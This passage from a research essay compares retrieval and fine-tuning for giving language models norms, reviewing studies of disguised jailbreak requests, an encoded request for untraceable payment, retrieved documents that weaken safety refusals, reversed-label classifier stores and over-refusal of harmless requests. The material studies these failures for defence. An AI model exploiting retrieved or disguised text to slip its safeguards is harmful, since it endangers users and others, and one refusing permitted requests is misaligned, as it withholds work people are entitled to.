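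Σ KL( p(· | q, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ) ‖ p(· | q, c, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ′) )

KL measures how much one set of next-token probabilities differs from another, and it is zero when they are the same. The model being trained has weights θ, and the copy that reads the policy has weights θ′. As the sum shrinks, the trained model's weights come to produce the effect that c had through the context.

| How Qwen2.5-7B received the policy | Harmful answers, plain requests | Harmful answers, disguised requests | Harmless requests answered | Knowledge, science and maths |
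|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2.2 | 62.3 | 94.4 | 43.8 |
| In the prompt | 0.3 | 33.3 | 85.2 | 44.9 |
| Fine-tuning on sample answers | 0.6 | 13.7 | 81.6 | 38.0 |
| Self-distillation | 0.0 | 12.4 | 88.8 | 44.6 |

*Percent. Lower is better in the first two columns of figures and higher in the last two.*

Putting the policy in the prompt was enough to stop plain requests, but a third of the disguised ones still succeeded. Fine-tuning on sample answers stopped more of the disguised requests but reduced the model's general ability, much as fine-tuning in *NORMCRAFT* damaged performance on an unrelated test. Self-distillation mostly avoided this loss. All three methods made the model refuse more harmless requests, and RAG-Pref may have the same side effect.

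With the policy in the prompt, the larger Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers to only 12.6 percent of the disguised requests, compared with 4.8 percent after self-distillation. The gap may be smaller still in today's much stronger models. These results are compatible with the success of RAG-Pref, because Wu and colleagues used one general policy for every request, whereas RAG-Pref supplied examples chosen for each attack. The two studies also used different training methods.

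Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI developed for its reasoning models, also moves a policy into the weights, but it trains the model to recall the policy's text. According to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), earlier methods used a safety policy only to judge or label training answers, so the model had to infer the standard from the results. OpenAI instead starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without safety data. It puts the relevant part of the policy into the prompt and has the model reason about a request before answering. It then removes the policy from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on the remaining prompt, the reasoning, which refers to the policy, and the answer. Finally, it uses reinforcement learning with a reward model that is given the policy.

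In one example, a user encoded a request for a payment method that the police could not trace. The model decoded it, recalled that the policy forbids helping people break the law, and refused, even though the policy was not in its prompt. OpenAI found that o1, the first model it trained this way, resisted attacks better than GPT-4o and leading models from Anthropic and Google, and refused fewer harmless requests. These models differed in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

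A model trained to recall a policy needs no retriever, so no search can miss the relevant rule, and the policy takes up no space in the prompt. But the model may recall the policy incorrectly, and it will keep recalling the old version after its developer publishes a new one. Models that read the policy each time, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, suit policies that change.

### Updating a system that is already in use

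In *Class-RAG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues at Meta (2024) built a classifier that labels prompts as safe or unsafe, and tested how far a library of examples could adapt it to new material. The library held 7,050 prompts, about half of them safe, each with a label and a short explanation written by a language model. For every new prompt, the retriever fetched the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones, so the classifier always saw the closest examples of both kinds, unlike the models in the Bluesky test.

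The classifier was a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights, which the researchers had fine-tuned to judge prompts using retrieved examples. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model in the usual way, without retrieval. They scored both by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if a classifier ranks every unsafe prompt above every safe one. Both classifiers scored 1 on new prompts from the dataset they were trained on.

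On I2P++, an outside dataset, the filter with retrieval scored only 0.229, and the competing filter scored 0.165. After the researchers added 1,691 examples from I2P++ and another outside dataset to the library, the retrieval filter's score on I2P++ rose to 0.791 with no change to its weights.

This is strong evidence that the library can change the classifier's verdicts, but weak evidence that retrieval beats fine-tuning. The new examples came from the validation split of the same datasets, so they closely resembled the test prompts, and the rival model was never trained on them. I2P++ also offered a shortcut, because its unsafe items were all prompts for image generators, while its safe items were captions of ordinary photographs. The added examples may have helped the classifier tell prompts from captions rather than harmful content from harmless content.

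Adding only 212 examples raised the average score from 0.235 to 0.501 on test prompts that the researchers had altered with typing errors and other disguises, and adding all 1,691 raised it to 0.677. The classifier scored 0.303 with no examples, which was better than its score with the original library. Irrelevant examples were therefore worse than none, as with the retrieved norms in *NORMCRAFT*. The image-guardrail study found that requiring a minimum similarity helps. When captions guided the search, retrieval raised F1 by 17 points if the system ignored precedents below a set similarity, and by 11 points if it always used the closest one.

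Other researchers have made narrower changes to a norm. *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) describes a hate-speech filter that retrieves passages from a written policy. By editing the policy, the developers changed which identity groups the filter protected, without retraining it or reducing its overall performance. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that uses precedents instead. It reduces each post to a structured description, retrieves similar cases and decides by a vote. These steps stay fixed after release, so every policy change has to be made by changing the case library.

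### Time and cost

Halloran timed both methods on the 14B model. DPO training took 13.3 hours on one graphics processor, while preparing the store for RAG-Pref took about six seconds. RAG-Pref needs more time and memory to answer requests, because the model must read the examples with every request. Answering the test set took 1.8 hours with RAG-Pref and 1.4 hours without it, and memory use rose from 1.3 to 1.7 gigabytes per batch. At that rate, the added time would equal the 13.3 hours of training after about 33 runs of the test set. A busy service would reach that point quickly, but if it used DPO, it would have to repeat the training whenever its norms changed.

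A fixed prompt takes less computation to process than one with retrieved examples. Lin and colleagues point out that software can process URIAL's three examples once and reuse the result, whereas retrieved examples differ from request to request. An employer with only a few rulings could therefore put them all in every prompt, which would also remove the risk that the retriever misses one.

Chen and colleagues estimate that an addition to the Class-RAG library takes effect in minutes to hours, while retraining a classifier takes days to weeks. Training their classifier took less than 3.5 hours of processor time, so most of the retraining delay comes from collecting and labelling examples and testing the result. A careful operator would do some of this work for a retrieval library too, so the practical difference may be smaller than the figures of 13.3 hours and six seconds suggest.

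Retrieval has a further advantage for a company that serves many customers. As Han notes, the same servers can run one model for everyone and add different examples for each customer, while fine-tuning requires a separate set of weights for each. Customers may also be unable to fine-tune the model if its developer keeps the weights private.

### Which method reaches further beyond its examples?

Evidence on which method generalises better is mixed. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) gave models the same new information in the prompt or through fine-tuning, then asked questions that required them to go beyond it. Overall, models generalised more flexibly from the prompt. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) used artificial languages with exact grammars. Fine-tuning was better at judging new strings like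 those in the examples, but neither method had an advantage on strings of a different kind. Changing the symbols while keeping the grammar affected learning from the prompt more than it affected fine-tuning.

Both studies suggest mistakes to look for, though neither concerned norms. A model fine-tuned on a ruling about sick leave might fail to apply it to an out-of-office message. A model that reads the ruling in its prompt might apply it less reliably when the new case uses different words. The first study also remedied narrow fine-tuning by having a model draw inferences from the information in its prompt and adding those inferences to the training data.

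These experiments avoid one limit of retrieval by putting the relevant information directly into the prompt. *CARO* (2026), a paper on content moderation, argues that a system that reasons from retrieved cases depends on the analogies in its database. Fine-tuning data has gaps too, but a trained disposition operates on every request, whether or not a search succeeds.

### Choosing between them

Retrieval suits norms that change often, differ between customers or are based on only a few dozen decisions. It works best when most new cases resemble old ones and the model is capable enough to use the examples. Fine-tuning suits norms that are stable and apply to everyone, especially when users have a reason to disguise their requests or keep pushing after a refusal. It is also better when the same norm applies to millions of requests, since the model doesn't have to read it each time.

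Most operators can use both retrieval and fine-tuning. The employer in the toy example could rely on the developer's training to make the assistant careful with medical information, and keep its own decisions about consent in the store. If ruling E proved sound over a year of use and the employer had access to the weights, it could use self-distillation to teach the model to act as though the ruling were always in its prompt. The system would then not need to retrieve the ruling, but the employer could no longer withdraw the permission just by deleting ruling E. It would have to retrain the model or write a new ruling that could override what the model had learned.

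## What happens when a retrieved ruling contradicts the model's training?

When a retrieved text contradicts a fact that a model learned in training, current models usually follow the text. They do so less often when the fact was well learned and they have already given an answer, and least often when they are instructed to rely on their training. The outcome is harder to predict when the conflict is over norms. When researchers reversed every label in a safety classifier's store of examples, the classifier labeled almost all harmless content as harmful but still approved little of the harmful content. Retrieval can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, even if the documents are harmless and contain no rulings.

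### Conflicts over facts

Researchers usually create a factual conflict by putting a false statement in the prompt, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asking for the capital of Poland. They also ask the question without the statement to find out what the model learned in training. If the answer changes from Warsaw to London, the false statement has overridden the training.

A model's answer alone doesn't show whether it noticed that a retrieved text contradicts its training. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a page that wrongly claims cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A model that denies this may have spotted the error, ignored the page or repeated what it learned in training. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash state both the answer the text implied and its own answer, then resolve any difference. On 2,250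 questions with falsified documents, this raised accuracy from 63.0 to 78.1 percent. Instructing the model to override the text where it contradicted established facts achieved 73.5 percent, so most of the gain came from alerting the model to possible conflicts. The model also gave its own answer with the text in view, so the text may have influenced that answer.

Early studies seemed to contradict each other. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models still gave their trained answers about 47 percent of the time. In 2024, Jian Xie and colleagues used fluent passages that contradicted what the models had learned, and the models followed the text about 96 percent of the time. Jeripity Venkata's *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes such differences to the strength of the evidence, the strength of the training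 and the nature of the task. When a researcher swaps one name, the false claim looks implausible because the rest of the passage still describes the original person, an inconsistency that is absent when the whole passage is written around the false claim.

This explanation of the two early results is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because Jeripity Venkata did not vary the quality of the evidence shown to the model. The studies also appeared three years apart, so newer models may account for part of the difference in results. Jeripity Venkata did test the other two factors, using questions mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each prompt included one false sentence, such as a wrong name for a film's director. Sometimes the sentence came with the question, and sometimes the user presented it as a new source after the model had answered. In a further test, the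 instructions specified which source the model should trust.

| Model | Sentence shown with the question | Shown after the model had answered, obscure facts | Shown after the model had answered, well-known facts | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 100 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
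| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 100 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 100 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 100 | 70.8 |

*Percent of answers that followed the false sentence.*

The instruction had the largest effect. When told to use the document, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed the sentence every time; when told to use their own knowledge, they rarely did. Except with Llama, how well known a fact was, measured by Wikipedia page views, made little difference until the model had given an answer. If norms work the same way, a ruling retrieved with an employee's first message will have more effect than one retrieved after the assistant has already refused.

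Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran the capitals test on 31 open models, many of them small or old. Larger models tended to keep their trained answers more often. Most models also did so more for countries that people often write about, but two of the larger ones, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, did not. Replacing the bare false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to give the false answer, which supports Jeripity Venkata's point about the strength of evidence. The wording of the question mattered at least as much, shifting the share of trained answers in Qwen3-14B by as much as 95 percentage points. A test that uses only one form of question is therefore a poor measure of how firmly a model holds to its training.

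Whether retrieved text overrides a model's training also depends on the kind of fact it contradicts. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that facts which change over time or depend on one's viewpoint were harder to override than facts which never change. But changing facts are the ones that most need updating. Norms also change and are open to dispute, so they may be similarly resistant. Augenstein adds that artificial tests exaggerate the problem, since documents retrieved in practice seldom contradict a model outright.

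### Giving the retrieved text more weight

An operator that runs its own model can make it rely more on retrieved text without retraining it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced a method called context-aware decoding. At each step, software computes the model's scores for the next token with and without the retrieved text, and then exaggerates the difference. In the notation used earlier, the probability of the next token becomes

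p(xᵢ) = softmax[ (1 + α) · z(xᵢ | q, c, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) − α · z(xᵢ | q, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ]

Here z is the model's raw score for a candidate token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary decoding, and larger values give the retrieved text more weight.

Suppose the next token determines whether the assistant discloses the reason for an absence or declines. The probability of disclosure is 0.1 without ruling E (odds of 1 to 9) and 0.4 with the ruling in the prompt (odds of 2 to 3). When there are only two options, the formula raises the odds with the ruling to the power 1 + α and divides them by the odds without it to the power α. With α = 1, the new odds are (2/3)² ÷ (1/9) = 4, so the probability of disclosure is 0.8. With α = 0.5, it is about 0.62. At either value, the assistant follows the ruling more often than not, whereas in ordinary decoding it would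 decline 60% of the time even with the ruling in the prompt.

The method takes extra computation. According to *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023), the model processes the request and the answer twice, though it reads the retrieved text only once. More seriously, the method distorts good answers when there is no conflict to resolve. Zhou, Li and colleagues tested it on Llama 3 8B in *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026). Accuracy rose from 47.2 to 56.0 percent on questions about passages with swapped names, but fell from 88.6 to 55.8 percent on an ordinary general-knowledge quiz. They therefore trained a small classifier to predict conflicts from the model's attention to the text, and adjusted the decoding only where it predicted one. This raised accuracy to 65.3 percent on the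 swapped names and kept it at 88.0 percent on the quiz.

All of these tests reward faithfulness to the text, but a store of rulings will sometimes return an irrelevant, outdated or planted entry. A high α would amplify that entry as much as a sound one.

### Where the two answers compete inside the model

Researchers know roughly where in the network a factual conflict is resolved, but not how to control it reliably. Fouilhé and colleagues used the logit lens, a technique that shows which answer the network would produce if it ended at a given layer. In every model family they tested, the false answer and the trained one separated decisively only in the second half of the network.

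Attention heads are the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. In earlier studies, some heads seemed to promote answers from the context and others trained knowledge. But later work, which Fouilhé and colleagues cite, found that heads can switch between these roles when the degree of conflict between context and training changes slightly, so disabling one head is not a dependable way to make a model follow retrieved rulings. This research also concerns short facts, such as the name of a capital, and a decision to refuse a request may depend on other parts of the network.

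### Why norms may behave differently

A document about Poland is evidence about a question that has a correct answer. Ruling E, by contrast, makes disclosure acceptable, and it can do so only because the employer has authority over the assistant. A ruling from someone without that authority should have no effect, however well written or plausible it is.

A model picks up capital cities as a by-product of predicting text, whereas developers deliberately train it to refuse certain requests and to keep refusing when users argue. An instruction to follow the document worked every time in Jeripity Venkata's test. But if the document permits something harmful, a model might reasonably treat the same instruction as an attempt to get around a refusal.

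There is some evidence that models follow norms in their context less readily than they accept facts. *Geometry of Values* (2026) used ethical dilemmas in which a policy stating which values took priority determined the right choice. Models that had not been fine-tuned had trouble following a policy in the prompt. Some of their errors reflected a preference for certain values, and others a preference for options in a certain position. Larger models were still unreliable when prompted, while models with only one to three billion weights learned to apply a policy consistently through fine-tuning.

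*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave models 20 examples of one person's moral choices and asked them to predict that person's other choices. The examples barely helped. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples reached 82 percent accuracy, so the examples contained enough information. The models may have failed because they were poor at inferring a person's priorities, rather than because their training kept them from applying those priorities.

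Past decisions can strongly affect a model's answers when training leaves a question open, as in the experiments by Yao and colleagues on refunds and claims. But training is unlikely to give a model a strong tendency either way on refunds, so those results don't show what happens when a ruling contradicts a norm that developers deliberately trained into it.

### A store with every label reversed

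Chen and colleagues at Meta tested such a conflict with Class-RAG, their retrieval-based safety classifier. They reversed the label on every example in its library and removed the explanations, so a harmless prompt would retrieve similar harmless prompts labelled "unsafe", and vice versa for harmful prompts. They then repeated the test on new prompts from the dataset they had used for training.

| Test prompts | Judged safe, correct labels | Judged safe, reversed labels | Verdicts that changed |
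|---|---|---|---|
| 8,184 harmless prompts | 8,181 | 39 | 99.49% |
| 9,076 harmful prompts | 0 | 1,115 | 12.29% |

For harmless prompts, the store almost completely overrode the classifier's training, but for harmful prompts it rarely did. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the safety fine-tuning of Llama 3, the classifier's base model. They suggest that this fine-tuning had taught the model to avoid harmful responses and to remember what unsafe content looks like. If so, a store can tighten a trained norm much more easily than loosen one. This would also fit the Bayesian account of in-context learning, since the four examples that Class-RAG retrieves may be too few to overcome a strong prior.

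This explanation may be wrong. Meta released Llama 3 8B both with and without safety fine-tuning, and Chen and colleagues call their starting model "Llama-3-8b", which is normally the name of the version without it. If they used that version, the difference must have another cause.

The classifier's fine-tuning is an obvious possible explanation. It used thousands of correctly labelled prompts from the same source, and the classifier separated safe from unsafe test prompts perfectly. A harmful prompt usually contains words that mark it as harmful, whatever labels the examples carry. A harmless prompt may contain nothing that marks it as harmless, so the classifier would depend more on the labels. This asymmetry could arise even in a model with no safety training.

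The classifier may also have learned to answer "unsafe" when its examples make no sense. With reversed labels, it answered "unsafe" for 93 percent of all prompts. A classifier that gave this answer for every prompt whenever the library seemed wrong would have produced a similar table without following the library.

Finally, the reversed labels may have been equally influential in both directions. Suppose they multiply the odds by 100 in favour of the store's label. A harmless prompt that starts at 20 to 1 in favour of "safe" ends at 5 to 1 in favour of "unsafe", so the verdict changes. A harmful prompt that starts at 1,000 to 1 in favour of "unsafe" ends at 10 to 1 in favour of "unsafe", so the verdict stays the same. Counting changed verdicts cannot distinguish this from a real difference in influence, but comparing the classifier's probabilities could.

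Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by repeating the test on versions of one model with and without safety training, and by using labels with no moral content, such as "sport" and "music". If the asymmetry appeared only with safety labels and only after safety training, Meta's explanation would be much stronger.

### Does a store tighten norms more easily than it loosens them?

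Results from other experiments are mixed. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found that harmful text in the retrieved documents can make a model refuse harmless requests. Retrieval can therefore make a model more restrictive unintentionally.

But Weng and colleagues compared strict and lenient policies and found that models also become more permissive under a lenient one. A written policy may loosen a verdict more effectively than four mislabelled examples because it states explicitly what is permitted.

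Safety classifiers can become more permissive even without such a policy. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025), five models judged 6,795 harmful requests with and without harmless Wikipedia passages in the prompt. The passages changed 10.9 percent of the verdicts on average, and 72 percent of those changes went from "unsafe" to "safe". For Llama Guard 4, they changed 24 percent of the verdicts, and about nine in ten of those changes went from "unsafe" to "safe".

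These figures don't prove that loosening is easier, though. Every request was harmful and the classifiers had correctly flagged most of them at first, so more verdicts could become wrong than could be corrected. Random changes to the verdicts would produce a similar imbalance. The same caution applies to the reversed-label test, in which nearly every verdict started out correct.

The evidence is therefore too weak to support a general rule that stores tighten norms more easily than they loosen them. An employer that adds a ruling should test it on cases it newly permits as well as cases it newly forbids. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) confirms that harmful demonstrations in the context can also weaken trained refusals.

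### When harmless documents make a model less safe

A system can lose some of its trained caution even if nothing in the store contradicts that training. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without five passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave markedly more unsafe answers with retrieval. For Llama 3 8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3 to 9.2 percent.

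The passages explain only part of the increase. Two other models checked the passages and found no harmful answer to the question in 94.7 percent of cases. The table separates those cases from the rest.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
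| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |

*Percent of answers judged unsafe, for five of the 11 models.*

Safe documents barely affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemma's figures look good because it tended to refuse questions in general. It refused 22 percent of harmless ones, often because it wrongly concluded that the documents didn't contain the answer.

When An and colleagues examined unsafe answers that followed safe documents, they found that the model sometimes turned harmless information to a harmful purpose. At other times it added harmful details from its own training, despite instructions to use only the documents. Adding just one document was enough to change the model's behaviour. They suspect that safety training, which mostly uses plain questions, carries over poorly to summarising sources. A relevant document may also make a topic look acceptable,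 and once the model starts to answer, it draws on everything it learned in training.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but later studies found similar effects. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) reports that giving a small Llama agent access to retrieval reduced its safety, and that neither the amount of retrieved text nor the accuracy of the search explained much of the change. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested eight open models with web pages that differed in their stance on a harmful request. Even pages that warned against the request increased harmful compliance by 25 percent on average, compared with no retrieval. The effect was strongest when the page was relevant, which is also what makes a page useful. Fetching the page in a separate step before the request arrived reduced the harm somewhat.

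The most controlled replication supports only part of the original finding. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, selected the documents directly instead of using a retriever. They asked five open models 346 harmful questions, with documents that contained the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, or random harmless documents. All five models gave unsafe answers most often when the documents contained the answer. Documents on the same topic without the answer clearly increased unsafe answers only in Qwen2.5-7B, and slightly increased them in Phi-4.

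Random documents produced the safest behaviour, so a longer prompt is not enough to cause the problem. However, the models in that condition often refused because the documents lacked the requested information, not because the request was harmful. The models could therefore stop refusing if the retriever found a document that contained it.

These studies used encyclopaedia articles and web pages, but an agent's records of its own work can have a similar effect. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes agents that retrieve notes on earlier tasks. A harmless note about lighting something may lead to an unsafe action in a sensitive household situation. The paper attributes this to the form of the notes, which describe how to carry out actions and so encourage the agent to act. A store of mostly helpful answers could have the same bias, and rulings that record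 refusals might counteract it. In any case, the employer in the toy example should repeat its safety tests with the store attached, including tests on topics that no ruling mentions.

### Which source is meant to win?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both stated how their models should rank retrieved text. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank instructions by source, with OpenAI's own rules first, then the application developer's, then the user's. Quoted text, attached files and tool outputs have no authority by default, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information unless someone with authority has told it to follow them. Anthropic's constitution takes a similar position on documents, search results and tool outputs. Claude should take account of the instructions they contain, but should decide what to do based on guidance from Anthropic, the operator and the user.

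Ruling E's status could therefore depend on how it reaches the model. If the employer's software places it among the employer's own instructions, it has the employer's authority. If the assistant finds it with a search tool, it is only information unless the employer's instructions make rulings in the store binding. An employer that wants its rulings to be binding should say so explicitly, and Jeripity Venkata's results suggest that such a sentence can make a large difference. Even a binding ruling cannot permit what the model's developer forbids outright.

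Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should also apply more scrutiny to requests that unlock behaviour than to requests to be more careful. If a store did tighten Claude's norms more easily than it loosened them, that would be partly by design. Mistakes from being too strict are also easier to fix than mistakes from being too permissive, since an employee who is wrongly refused can ask a manager, but nobody can take back a disclosed diagnosis.

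In *SoFA*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed training models to follow whatever rule is in the context and to put it above the user's requests. They first tested existing models on 55 rules that required a particular sentence in certain answers, such as those giving dietary advice. A model passed if it included the sentence when the rule applied and left it out when it didn't. About half of the relevant requests also urged the model to break the rule. No model passed on more than 40 percent of the rules. GPT-4 resisted conflicting requests better than GPT-3.5 but scored lower overall because it more often applied rules to unrelated requests.

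For training, Lu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 generate about 20,000 rules and 42,000 requests. Some requests fell under the rule, some were unrelated and some tried to make the model violate it. GPT-3.5 reasoned about which instruction should prevail and then wrote the answer to be learned. Basic principles such as avoiding harm ranked at least as high as the rule in the context, so that the model would reject a harmful rule. The researchers then trained smaller models to minimise the sum of two terms. For one request q with rule r, it is

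−log p(y | r, q) − log p(y′ | q)

Here y is the answer that follows the rule, and y′ is an ordinary answer to the same request from a model that has not learned the rules. The first term rewards the model for following the rule when it is in the context. The second rewards it for answering normally when the rule is absent, so that it doesn't memorise the rule-following answers.

This is the reverse of self-distillation, in which the policy's effect remains when the policy is absent. Lu and colleagues report that their models adapted to rules they had not seen in training, though the models were from the Llama 2 era and the rules were mostly synthetic. The second term is especially useful for an employer that expects to revise its rulings, because it trains the model to stop following a rule once the rule is removed.

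## Who writes the rulings, and how are they revised?

The simplest arrangement is for whoever runs an AI system to write its rulings and change them at will. Researchers have proposed a more open process, in which experts identify the considerations that matter and members of the public judge the cases, but they have not shown that it produces a good store of rulings. Revision needs care because a binding ruling also ranks the considerations on either side of its case, and a later ruling can contradict that ranking without anyone noticing. Legal theory offers an exact test for such contradictions, but its support comes from proofs, not experiments with language models.

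### Building a store from cases

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe a four-step process for building a store in *Case Repositories*, using legal advice as their example. They first collected 33 "seed cases", which are questions someone might ask an AI system. Many came from r/legaladvice, a Reddit forum. In one seed case, the owner of a mobile game company that sold user data and showed advertisements asked what the company's legal strategy should include.

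The second step was to find out which facts matter. In August 2023, the researchers held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, most of them lawyers in the United States and Britain. The experts considered five kinds of response to each question: a warning that the question broke the content policy, a refusal with advice to see a professional, a general answer, a specific answer that cited laws, and a follow-up question. They said which kinds they would be content to have the public receive, and what their choice depended on. For the game company, their choice depended on, among other things, where the company operated, whether any users were minors, and whether the advertisers also collected data.

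In the third step, GPT-4 was given a seed case, one of the experts' dimensions and the number of variations to write. For the dimension of advertisers' data collection, it wrote three versions of the game company's question, in which the advertisers collected no data, collected it separately, or shared it with the company. Such near-copies are informative because if people accept a specific answer in the first version but not in the last, the advertisers' conduct must have made the difference.

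In the last step, paid raters from the public score each of the five responses from 1 to 5 on how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. They can also repair variations that make no sense, and the repaired cases go back for rating. Feng and colleagues expect a case to make a weak precedent if people don't care about its outcome, which SPICA's contrast score measures.

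The paper reports no results from this last step, which Feng and colleagues called "proposed" in an earlier version. It also doesn't test whether a model behaves better with the finished repository. Someone would also have to turn the ratings into rulings, and decide what to do with a response that averages 3 because half the raters approve and half object. Since the rating questions don't ask for reasons, the record would show what the public preferred but not why.

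Professional bodies have long issued rulings that give reasons. Bruce McLaren's SIROCCO, a machine ethics program from the early 2000s, used published opinions of the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States. For a new case, it suggested relevant past cases and articles of the engineers' code, and left the decision to a person. People first had to translate each case into a restricted formal vocabulary, which language models could now do much faster, though not always correctly.

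### Agreeing on cases but not on principles

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) argues that cases suit a divided public better than principles do. It draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who holds that people can often agree on an outcome, and on a modest reason for it, without agreeing on anything deeper, which he calls an "incompletely theorized agreement". For instance, two people may agree that a website should handle children's data more strictly than adults', one because they think children cannot give meaningful consent and the other because they distrust advertisers.

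Agreement on principles is harder to reach than agreement on cases, and may mean less. In 2023, Anthropic invited about a thousand people to propose and vote on principles for a model. Caputo points out that the resulting 75 principles were those the majority favoured, and would govern the model even for people who voted against them. A principle such as "be fair" also leaves the model to work out from its training data what counts as fair, whereas decided cases show what people meant by it.

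Caputo also sets out objections to the case-based approach. One is that the experts in *Case Repositories* chose the dimensions along which cases varied, so the public could judge only the differences those experts thought important. A store built this way may be unrepresentative even if thousands of people rate its cases.

A deeper objection is that any two cases are alike in countless ways, and the cases themselves don't determine which similarities matter. A model that reads a strict ruling about a game company with young users might apply it to other cases because they involve young users, games or advertising. Ruling out every wrong reading with examples would require a store covering nearly every possible case.

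In a hard case, a judge or a model can therefore pick whichever analogy supports a preferred outcome. Sunstein replies that general principles constrain even less. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation by appealing to the public welfare, without testing that principle against the full range of related cases. But the court's opinion also used an analogy, so the example shows that both methods can fail but doesn't show that analogies are safer.

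Caputo would replace the experts' dimensions with public deliberation. People would choose principles, a language model would write cases that test them, and people who had chosen different principles would judge the same case and explain their judgments. Where they agreed, the decision would enter the store as a fixed point. Caputo proposed this in a 2024 essay that calls for experiments. At the time, nobody had used the *Case Repositories* team's approach to train a language model. Caputo has since begun working with that team. Dropping the experts would lose specialist knowledge, because a lay rater may not know, for example, that privacy law differs from state to state. It seems better to keep the experts' dimensions and let the public add to them.

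### What a ruling commits the store to

A store written by many people over several years will probably contain decisions that conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, individuals often just try to get each question right, while institutions tend to regard a departure from an earlier decision as inconsistent. An assistant that answers thousands of people on an organisation's behalf is in an institution's position, so its operator needs a way to find conflicting decisions.

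In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, the philosopher John Horty argues for a "reason model" of precedent, in which courts are best understood as gradually building a shared ranking of reasons, not as making and amending rules. *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (Canavotto, 2022) states the model compactly. Each relevant fact is a factor that favours one side. A ruling consists of the factors present, the decision, and the reason for the decision, which is one or more of the factors favouring the winning side.

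Suppose a ruling rests on reason U although factors V favoured the other side. It establishes that U outweighs V:

V < U

It also establishes that U outweighs any part of V, and still outweighs V when more factors on U's side are added. A new ruling is allowed only if adding it does not make the store imply both that U outweighs V and that V outweighs U, for any pair of opposing reasons.

Take a pharmacy's assistant that answers questions about medicines. A woman asks how many of her father's sleeping tablets would be dangerous. She is his caregiver, which favours answering, but earlier in the conversation she wrote that she did not want to go on living, which favours refusing. The pharmacy rules that the assistant should withhold the number and offer help, and it gives the sign of self-harm as the reason. Call this ruling F. It establishes

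{caregiver} < {self-harm sign}

The table shows what the pharmacy may then decide in two later cases.

| Factors in the new case | Proposed decision and reason | What it would establish | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm sign, caregiver | Answer, because the user is a caregiver | {self-harm sign} < {caregiver} | No |
| Self-harm sign, caregiver | Refuse, because of the self-harm sign | {caregiver} < {self-harm sign} | Yes |
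| Self-harm sign, caregiver, verified prescriber | Answer, because the user is a caregiver | {self-harm sign} < {caregiver} | No |
| Self-harm sign, caregiver, verified prescriber | Answer, because the user is a verified prescriber | {self-harm sign} < {verified prescriber} | Yes |
| Self-harm sign, caregiver, verified prescriber | Refuse, because of the self-harm sign | {caregiver, verified prescriber} < {self-harm sign} | Yes |

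When the factors are the same as in ruling F, the pharmacy must refuse. If it has also verified that the user is a doctor with the right to prescribe, it may distinguish the case, which means deciding the other way because of a relevant difference. Ruling F involved no prescriber, so it doesn't settle how a prescriber's status weighs against a sign of self-harm. The pharmacy must base its answer to the doctor on this new factor and not on her being a caregiver, because that reason was already judged too weak in ruling F.

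Under the model, the pharmacy may answer the doctor but does not have to. Doctors can be at risk of suicide too, so the pharmacy might sensibly refuse again. Either choice would bind later decisions.

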